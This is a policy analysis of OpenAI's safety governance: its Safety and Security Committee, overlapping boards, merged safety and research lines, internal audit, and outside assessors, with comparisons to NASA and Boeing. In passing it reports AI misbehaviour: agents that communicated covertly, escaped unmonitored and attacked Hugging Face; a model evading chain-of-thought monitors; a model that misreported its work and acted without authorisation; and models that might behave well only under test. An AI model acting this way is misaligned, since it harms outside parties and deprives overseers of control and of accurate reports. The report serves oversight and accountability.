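The memorandum also requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. This rule is unusual for the board of a business, but it would be hard to enforce, because a director who wants an early launch for the money can nearly always find a reason in the mission. She could argue that the model will help scientists, or that a less careful rival will otherwise take the lead.

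The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and must stay off the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, but he has no vote there. He receives everything that the company's directors regularly receive, along with any further information they get about the safety and security of AI. This lets him follow the company's plans without owing it a director's loyalty. However, these rights cover only information that reaches the board. If managers keep a problem from the directors, they keep it from Kolter too, unless he already knows enough to ask. (OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separately allows the committee to demand reports.)

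It is also unclear what would happen if management refused to comply. The parties to the memorandum are OpenAI and the attorney general, who can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco. If the chief executive ignored a committee member, that member would probably turn first to the Foundation's board, which can dismiss the company's directors. That is a strong power, but the old board used a similar one when it fired Altman in 2023, and it then had to take him back.

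OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the SSC's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require his approval.

### The same directors on both boards

The committee had four members in 2025, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). These three could approve a launch plan as company directors and then review its safety for the Foundation. By September 2026, Kolter was still the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain. The two newest directors on both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

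The attorneys general expected some of these problems, and they require directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties, though one of the trainers is the company's chief compliance officer. Both states also require that by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, the Foundation have a second director who serves it alone.

Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board may meet that requirement. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) mentions no seat on the company's board. The terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) require only that two directors, including the SSC's chair, not serve on the company's board. California's wording instead requires one "current" Foundation director besides the chair, which could mean someone who was already a director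 in October 2025. If the rest of the committee is unchanged, it has five members with Christiano, and three of them, still a majority, also sit on the company's board.

When boards overlap, directors who know the company's plans can raise a safety problem early, and a chief executive may find it easier to accept a delay from colleagues than from strangers. But the same familiarity makes it harder for those directors to refuse the chief executive.

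#### Who tells the committee what is happening

All the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The company has about 200 people working on safety, according to trial coverage carried by TechYes (2026). The committee's members therefore depend on briefings from staff whose work they are supposed to check.

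The Foundation could change this fairly easily. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if they disagree. But nearly all the members of that board are also company directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the non-profit, whose committee can stop the company's launches, as a "grantmaking organization".

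The attack on Hugging Face shows how much a committee in this position could miss. OpenAI staff noticed in May 2026 that supposedly separate AI agents were exchanging messages, but didn't understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a security test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. The attack followed within days, and OpenAI took about a week to realise its own models were responsible.

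OpenAI has not disclosed what the SSC knew during those weeks. It may have known very little, since staff who don't recognise a danger have no reason to report it to a board committee. A power to stop releases would not have helped much, because the harm happened during testing. The committee might have helped if it had used its authority over development to set conditions for such tests in advance. OpenAI has since said that the SSC will oversee the company's investigation of the attack.

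#### The Foundation's own money

After the restructuring, the Foundation held a stake of about 26% in OpenAI, then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Not For Private Gain valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. At that valuation, a delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the Foundation about $2 billion on paper. The Foundation had announced in March that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

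The committee's members receive none of this money, and the rule that they consider only the mission is supposed to keep the share price out of their decisions. But the Foundation spends its wealth on its mission, including medical research and protection against the risks of AI, so a conscientious director could easily persuade herself that a richer Foundation does more good. This conflict of interest would remain even if every member of the SSC left the company's board.

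Route Fifty also reports that OpenAI did not answer questions about how it would protect the Foundation's independence. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain wants it to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would survive the sale.

### What the committee has done so far

In November 2025, O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential. Six months later, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee's requests for information had held up a model before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

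The delays are the best evidence that the committee affects releases. If they led to better safeguards, they improved some decisions well before they could have increased outsiders' trust, since hardly anyone outside the company knew about them. However, Kolter's wording leaves some doubt about the committee's power. The memorandum allows it to "require" safeguards, but Kolter spoke of requests both in court and in his earlier interview. The difference would matter only if management refused, which apparently hasn't happened.

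| Release | What management did | What OpenAI has disclosed about the SSC's part |
|---|---|---|
| o1, 2024 | Released it | Reviewed the safety assessment, together with the board |
| Two unnamed models, by May 2026 | Accepted a delay | Formally requested the delay |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Released it | No details |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Released it after postponing parts of the work | Not mentioned in the main safety announcements |
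| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Held it back | Not mentioned in the company's public explanation |

GPT-5.3-Codex could be one of the two unnamed models, since it came out before Kolter testified.

#### Clearing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold and declared its safeguards sufficient for release, which began two days later.

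The company had some good evidence for its decision. When testers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested the models on very difficult security tasks that gave them a tempting opportunity to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

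Other results were less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the company monitors for bad behaviour. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Someone had to decide whether better behaviour in tests made up for weaker monitoring. OpenAI presents the conclusion as the company's own and doesn't mention the SSC in either post.

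The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), relaying a TechCrunch article, nevertheless reports that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. This is compatible with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which management decides first and the committee can overrule it. The committee may have examined Astra closely without OpenAI mentioning it in posts written mainly for users. TechCrunch asked OpenAI what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the summer's incidents, but received no reply.

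The committee's judgement mattered especially in this case because OpenAI had no detailed standard for it to apply. The *Preparedness Framework* doesn't specify safeguards for a model at the Critical level. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached that level, but *Not For Private Gain* found that the company designated Astra as Critical without having done so. Anyone reviewing the release therefore had to decide what counted as safe enough while the company was waiting to launch.

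#### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Greek news site Reporter.gr (2026), the company had planned to release the model in October. The model was better than its predecessors at long tasks without human help, but it misled users more often about what it had done. It also acted without permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

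Both reports describe this as the company's decision, and neither mentions the SSC. The announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, where it has often presented new models, so holding the model back was probably embarrassing as well as expensive. The decision shows that OpenAI's management will sometimes refuse a release on safety grounds.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case is weaker evidence about what happens when safety and profit conflict. Businesses don't want to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and gives a false account of its work, so the model's faults also made it a worse product. A model that customers loved but that slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe would be a harder test. Management may also have acted because it expected the SSC to object, in which case the committee influenced the decision without having to make one itself.

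#### The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the framework required against a model acting on its own in harmful ways. The group argued that this also broke a California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

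OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and the ability to work independently for long periods, and it did not believe this model had that ability. It also said it was confident it had complied with the law. Not For Private Gain mentions the accusation as one of several reasons to question OpenAI's compliance, but doesn't settle who was right.

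If the Midas Project's claim is correct, OpenAI failed to keep a commitment when it became inconvenient. OpenAI's reply is plausible, since the danger of a model acting on its own does depend on how long it can work unsupervised. But a company that clarifies an ambiguous rule after launching a model has a strong incentive to choose the reading that allowed the launch. A board committee would be a better judge of such questions. Under the October 2025 agreement, the SSC could have required the safeguards whichever reading was right, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone asked the SSC to do so.

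### How other developers arrange it

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust instead choose directors, and Anthropic designed the Trust so that they could eventually choose a majority of the board. This lets them influence every part of the business, including who runs it, but it is too slow a process to stop a release planned for next week. As Anthropic acknowledged in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

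Management has kept the power to approve releases. Under the versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2024 and 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. They had to share their decision with the board and the Trust before going ahead. The Trust can now also request outside reviews of Risk Reports, which gives the trustees better information but no veto.

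The SSC can act before a release but relies mostly on what the company tells it, while the Trust can get an outside opinion but has to leave the decision to others. A committee would be stronger than either if it could commission an outside review and hold the release until it had read the results, although reviews would have to be quick enough for the company to accept them.

The other large developers rely more on executives. Microsoft's 2025 framework gives the final decision on a high-risk model to executive officers or their delegates, and Meta's framework of the same year gives it to the company's leadership. At Google DeepMind, Google's Launch Review forum makes the decision. The boards of all these companies could overrule a manager, but OpenAI is unusual in having given that job to a specific committee and promised two state governments that it would keep that arrangement.

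### When a committee rarely says no

A committee that seldom blocks a release might be doing its job well, because managers who know it will refuse an unsafe model have good reason to fix the model first. But its members might also be too busy, too friendly with management or too poorly informed to object. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy non-profit, told O'Brien in 2025 that OpenAI's commitments could be "a really big deal" or "just be the words on paper", and that it was too early to know which. Calvin later helped write Not For Private Gain's review, which rates OpenAI as compliant on the power to halt releases but expresses doubt that the committee has the staff to use that power well.

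Kolter's testimony shows that the committee has intervened, but two formal requests don't show much more than that. Suppose two companies each propose 40 launches. At the first, two of the models are unsafe and the committee stops both. At the second, ten are unsafe and the committee stops only two, so eight unsafe models reach the public. We can therefore learn little from the number of delays without some idea of how many were needed.

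The lack of pushback is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's management may respect the committee, or the committee may ask for a delay only when the safety staff also want one or the launch was going to be late anyway. The most useful evidence would be a record, for each major release, of what the safety staff recommended, what the chief executive decided and what the committee then did. If the committee delayed a launch that both the staff and the chief executive favoured, that would be strong evidence that it judges for itself.

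It would also help to know how long the committee had to review the test results. A committee that receives them three weeks before a launch can ask for new experiments, but one that receives them the evening before can do little except approve the release or cause a crisis. OpenAI could publish this timing, along with whether the committee spoke to staff who disagreed with the recommendation and what changed during each delay. If serious problems kept appearing in models cleared without questions, the committee would look weak even if it had delayed many others.

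Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release both the contract that contains the approval right and the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. It also wants to know what staff and money the committee has, and when the committee learned of the incidents that led up to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could answer in the annual public reports it promised the attorneys general, the first of which was due around the end of October 2026.

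Kolter had a fair reason for keeping the committee's work confidential. Managers may speak less openly if they expect their words to be made public, and a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. But OpenAI could publish the number and length of the delays every year without naming the models, and release a fuller account of each case once the model is no longer in use.

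## Should the people who judge safety report to the people who build the model?

The staff who judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough probably should not report to the head of research, though the staff who build those safeguards can do so without much harm and may do better work there. In 2026 OpenAI put both groups under one executive in charge of research and safety. Official inquiries into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and the crashes of two Boeing airliners found serious faults in comparable arrangements, though the reforms that followed also had weaknesses. The reporting line matters even where a board committee can stop a launch, because the committee's members rely mostly on what managers tell them.

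### OpenAI's reorganisation

In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left and the company merged safety with research under a new vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The new vice president is Mia Glaese. Saachi Jain, who leads the safety work, reports to her, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). At the time, OpenAI had not yet traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, so the merger can't have been a response to that attack.

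Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave his reasons in a memo to staff. He cited faster release cycles and coordination problems, and wanted safety work to begin earlier in a model's development, according to a WIRED report relayed by PYMNTS in *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

There is a serious argument for having safety staff report to the people who build the model. Safety staff who work alongside the researchers during training can ask for different data or a different reward, which usually takes less work than fixing the model just before launch. They also learn about the model from the people who know it best.

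In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. According to the newspaper, senior staff in separate teams had taken over the work as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public (as relayed in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

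OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). OpenAI gave the same statement to ETV Bharat for *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article.

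Both accounts describe senior specialists handling separate risks, but they differ on whether those specialists still form a team. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February, will now concentrate on AI that improves itself. If nobody has replaced him, Jain may be the most junior person who sees all the risks together, and she also runs the rest of safety. Some dangers span specialties, so a model that is fairly good at both hacking and working unsupervised may be more dangerous than either specialist would conclude from her own tests.

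Adnkronos also lists three earlier safety teams that OpenAI dissolved within about two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. That history probably made many outsiders ready to believe the newspaper before OpenAI replied.

The chief executive still makes the release decision, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). But the people who supply the evidence now report indirectly to a manager who is also responsible for research and who can influence their priorities, deadlines and probably their pay.

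### The case for a separate line

Under a separate line, safety reviewers would have their own head, their own budget and direct access to the board.

Suppose a vice president has a fixed amount of computing power to allocate for the month. The researchers want to use it to finish a training run, while the safety staff want to repeat a test that gave an ambiguous result. If the vice president is responsible for both teams, they have to weigh the test against the launch date. If the safety staff had their own budget, they could repeat the test without that tradeoff.

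A separate head removes a subtler pressure. An executive responsible for the launch date may ask for one more check whenever a result is bad, but accept good results the first time. Even if she is honest and never suppresses a bad result, this habit will let some dangerous models through.

With direct access to the board, bad news passes through fewer people before the board hears it. At OpenAI, a tester's concern might pass through a subject lead, Jain, Glaese and the chief executive on its way to the board. If each of them passed on 80% of serious concerns, to take an illustrative figure, 41% would reach the board. If Jain could go straight to the board, 64% would. Managers also help the board when they filter out trivial worries. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can demand reports, but its members have to know what to ask for.

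Separation also has drawbacks. Researchers may treat an outside reviewer as a police officer and wait longer to tell her about problems. A developer also has few people who understand a new model well, and may not want to bar some of them from building it. Appointing a separate head of safety doesn't guarantee independence if the chief executive chooses her and can dismiss her.

A company could get most of the benefits of both arrangements by dividing the work. The staff who design safeguards would stay in research, where Mark Chen's argument applies in full. A smaller group outside research would set the pass marks, repeat the most important tests and sign the reports. This would duplicate some expertise, but a company of OpenAI's size can easily afford that.

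David Robinson, a safety lead who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, thinks developers should work more like "nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with layers of safeguards so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He complains mainly of a culture of extreme confidence and perpetual sprints, which a new reporting line alone would not fix. Other high-risk organisations have tried to take safety judgements away from the people who run the schedule, with mixed success.

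### NASA after Columbia

On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. The shuttle programme's managers controlled the schedule and the budget, and could waive technical requirements. Safety staff depended on the programme for funding. They attended the meetings about the foam but, according to the investigators, offered no independent challenge.

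After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created the office at its headquarters, but gave it no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere, who still got their funding from the programmes and centres they were checking. The Columbia investigators later concluded that NASA had not done what the commission intended.

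The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for technical requirements, rule on every waiver and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. At an AI developer, a similar group would control the thresholds in the safety framework and have no launch date to meet. A launch team that wanted an exception would have to ask this group.

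NASA set up such an authority. It first gave named senior engineers the power to rule on particular systems, then later moved the role to the engineering and safety organisations at its centres, outside the programmes' chain of command.

The reforms were tested in June 2006, at the readiness review for the shuttle Discovery. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded that they opposed the launch because foam might come loose again. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. Discovery flew safely in July.

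This was a clear improvement on 2003. The objections reached Griffin and were recorded, and he had to take responsibility for the risk publicly. But he also had to finish the space station before the shuttles retired, and nobody independent of that schedule stopped him. A separate reporting line makes it more likely that the person in charge hears an objection, but a veto like the SSC's is needed to make the objection binding.

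### Boeing's in-house certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees approve designs on its behalf. Under an older system, the FAA appointed these employees and they reported to it directly. Under the system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to Boeing managers, who dealt with the FAA.

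This had the advantage that OpenAI now hopes for. The certifiers knew the aircraft, worked near the engineers and could raise problems early.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, flight-control software had acted on false readings from a single sensor. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) described several cases in which certifiers knew of a problem and did not tell the FAA. It also published results from a 2016 Boeing survey, in which 39% of the certifiers who responded had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

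The committee also blamed the FAA, whose managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. So a direct reporting line to the regulator would have removed one obstacle, but it might not have prevented the crashes.

In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each certifier individually and barred Boeing's supervisors from interfering with the certifiers' work. Boeing also reorganised how it managed them. An expert panel set up by the FAA reported in February 2024 that the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the ranking that set the order of temporary layoffs.

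Boeing's certifiers at least owed a formal duty to a regulator, which they could cite if a manager pressured them, whereas safety reviewers at an AI developer usually act only for their employer. A developer that copies Boeing's reporting line but lets launch managers control reviewers' pay and job security would repeat the fault the panel found at Boeing.

### Three lines and one release

Banks and many other listed companies divide this kind of work using the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model, which Schuett (2023) describes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The people who run a business activity form the first line and are responsible for its risks. A second line of specialists helps, monitors and challenges them. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the company's risk controls work, and reports to the board.

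Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at biology. The developer's safety framework requires filters that block at least 99% of test requests for help with a dangerous pathogen.

| Line | Who | Work on this release |
|---|---|---|
| First | Researchers and product managers | Train the model, build the filters and run routine tests |
| Second | Risk specialists under their own head | Set the pass mark, attack the filters and report the remaining risk |
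| Third | Internal auditors | Check that the tests covered the version going out and that nobody moved the pass mark |

The filters block 97% of the test requests. The researchers improve them, run the same requests again and report 99%. A risk specialist writes new requests to check whether the filters have improved in general or only on the ones already tested. Later, an auditor compares the dates and notices that engineers changed the model after the final test. Nobody has been dishonest, but without the specialist and the auditor, the board would have approved the model based on a test result that no longer applied to it.

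Schuett distinguishes the last two lines by what each tells the board. The chief risk officer tells directors how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far they can trust that report.

The attack on Hugging Face suggests what an auditor might look for. Constantin reports that no monitoring was running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. An auditor could have found the gap without judging how capable the model was. Comparing practice with the rules would not have been enough, though, because OpenAI seems to have made such monitoring mandatory only afterwards. The company now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and an auditor could test this by staging an incident without warning and timing the response.

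OpenAI's July merger put much of the first two lines under the same vice president. The three lines model allows some blending of the two, as long as internal audit stays separate from management. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes no internal audit, so the blending removes a check that the company's published rules do not replace.

### Schuett's argument for internal audit

Schuett argues that AI developers should set up internal audit units because their methods for assessing risk are young and probably contain mistakes that nobody is looking for. Developers may fail to test for an important capability, or their tests may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the laboratory. The people who built the model may play down a worrying result, and a future model might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Auditors could sit in on discussions of results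 and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also read documents and interview staff to check whether the company follows its safety framework in practice or complies only on paper.

He also wants the board to be better informed. Part-time directors depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Those who can overrule a launch, such as the SSC's members, therefore need a source of information that the launch managers don't control.

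Schuett concedes that internal audit causes friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that added weeks or months. He suggests that such delays can also benefit the company, citing the $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company after its chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors could see those mistakes, and they may not punish a company for a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe. The commercial case for delay is therefore weakest for the risks that most threaten the public.

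Schuett also accepts that senior managers can capture internal audit by finding informal ways to influence it, even when it formally reports directly to the board. He therefore sees outside auditors as a necessary complement. The unit also depends on the skills of its staff, and few candidates understand both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett would train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. The auditors would also have no settled standard to audit against, and any standard they wrote might soon be out of date.

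The evidence for internal audit comes from other industries, where researchers have linked it with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. The link doesn't prove that auditors caused these results, because well-run companies may be more willing to pay for good auditors. When Schuett wrote, no leading AI developer seemed to have an internal audit unit, so nobody could study the effects of one there.

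He expects the first developer with an internal audit unit to improve its reputation. But he also mentions a concern from research on outside audits that an organisation's legitimacy may depend more on people seeing that it has auditors than on what the auditors do. A captured unit could therefore raise outsiders' trust without improving any release decision. Nobody appears to have tested this with an experiment like Gibson and Caldeira's on recusal.

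### What twelve safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checked how far twelve companies had committed to such arrangements. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each company's published framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a moderate one and up to 100% for an exemplary one. One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

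Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework falls under the company's independent internal audit. The researchers could not tell whether Microsoft's auditors examine the risks themselves or only check that staff follow the procedure.

OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, both scored 90% for a board committee that oversees risk. No other company scored above 25%. Companies have adopted these measures unevenly, as the other scores below also show (G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi).

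| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Board risk committee | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Senior executive dedicated to risk | 0% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| People who challenge management | 50% | 25% | 10% or less | 50% |
| Channels for staff concerns | 25% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The reporting line matters a lot at OpenAI because the company's framework gives nobody the job of telling its top committee whether the evidence is sound. That committee is strong, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sits below it, but leaders can decide without the SAG. OpenAI's column therefore shows only half marks for challenge.

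A company that took the best governance commitment from each of its rivals would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the companies could close much of this gap by adopting practices that already exist. Closing the gap is harder in the analysis of AI risks, where perhaps nobody knows the right method yet.

These scores rate written promises. A company could have excellent auditors and never mention them, or describe auditors who do nothing useful. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia almost certainly have internal auditors for their finances, so their zeros mean that their frameworks don't assign those auditors to AI safety. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether they scored G42 generously.

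Some of the scores are now out of date. Anthropic published a new policy in February 2026, after the assessment had closed, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Such a review gives the trustees a second opinion on a finished document, whereas internal auditors could follow the work behind it throughout the year. OpenAI's lack of a third line matters more now that the company has merged safety and research. It has been rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* since August 2026 and could use the revision to add one.

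### Taking a concern past the manager

Even with a good reporting line, a tester may come to believe that her manager is hiding a result. She then needs a way to reach the board without going through that manager.

Anthropic's arrangement was one of the two highest-scoring in the twelve-company study. Under the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promised to protect them from retaliation and not to use contracts that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. If a report concerned the officer's own conduct, it could go to one or more directors.

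A weakness of this design was that the Responsible Scaling Officer also approved releases, together with the chief executive. An employee who thought they had misjudged a model would have had to complain to one of them, unless she was willing to frame a disagreement about evidence as a complaint about the officer's conduct. Letting employees take any serious safety concern directly to a director would avoid this.

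OpenAI scored 25% because its framework has a policy on raising concerns but no commitment against retaliation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 75% and promises to protect staff who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

Schuett would let internal audit receive safety concerns from employees. His example is an engineer who sees early signs that a model is seeking power, but whose research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire her. Internal auditors don't work for the research lead and can take the case to the board. They are also inside the company, so the engineer can show them confidential or dangerous details without leaking anything. Schuett admits that this is not a typical role for internal audit.

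Events at OpenAI show why staff need a reliable internal route for raising concerns. The company dismissed three researchers whom it accused of giving confidential information to an AI safety organisation, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* (2026). If the accusation is right, OpenAI had a legitimate complaint, since details of a model's weaknesses can help attackers. But the researchers' colleagues will now think harder before talking to outsiders, even about problems that outsiders ought to know about. Robinson instead resigned and published his criticism in The Atlantic, by which time he could no longer influence the next launch from inside.

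A developer can have a reporting channel that its staff are afraid to use. In Boeing's survey, nearly three in ten of the certifiers who responded feared the consequences if they reported pressure. When people are afraid to report, a lack of reports doesn't show that nothing is wrong. A developer could ask its staff anonymously each year whether they would use the channel, and give the answers to the board. It could also require a written reply to every serious concern before anyone signs off on the model.

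The SSC could open a direct channel for OpenAI's staff within weeks by naming one of its directors to receive reports. That director would need at least one technically trained assistant who doesn't work for the company's managers. Otherwise she would have to ask the safety department to explain complaints about itself.

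## Do outside assessors earn more confidence than internal separation?

Outside assessors can give people better grounds for confidence than internal separation, but probably only if the company doesn't choose them, pay them or decide what they may publish. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in India, where auditors became much more truthful once polluting plants stopped hiring and paying them. OpenAI invited four outside organisations to work inside the company in November 2026, on terms that leave most of these decisions to OpenAI. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a review makes the public trust a developer more.

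### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires industrial plants that could pollute heavily to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants used to choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the regulator's help, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They divided 473 plants at random into two groups and followed them for two years. One group kept the old system. For the other group, the researchers made four changes:

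- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent a second team to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more when their readings matched the second team's.

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants violated the limit for soot and dust, when the true figure was 59%. Even if every reported violation was real, 52 of every 93 plants that passed were over the limit, or about 56%. A plant picked at random had a 59% chance of being over the limit, so the regulator learned almost nothing from a clean report.

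The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a pollution reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both the old and new systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the cut came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

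The researchers changed several things together, so we can't tell from the trial precisely how much each one contributed. An AI model's safety is also much harder to measure than soot. Teams that disagree about a chimney's soot emissions can measure them again, but two competent teams could run the same tests on a model and still disagree about whether it is safe. The auditors' incentive is the part of the trial that applies best to AI, because an assessor who depends on the developer for the next contract has the same reason to be lenient.

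### Four assessors inside OpenAI

Outsiders tested OpenAI's models before 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside reviews of the company's test methods and sessions in which specialists try the model on tasks from their field. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning. The developers then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

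OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a further step, bringing four assessors into the company. They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against the people who control them; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models.

| Assessor | What it examines | Announced access |
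|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safety controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures OpenAI may have missed | Versions of the model saved during that run, with transcripts and monitoring records |
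| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks, with a handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

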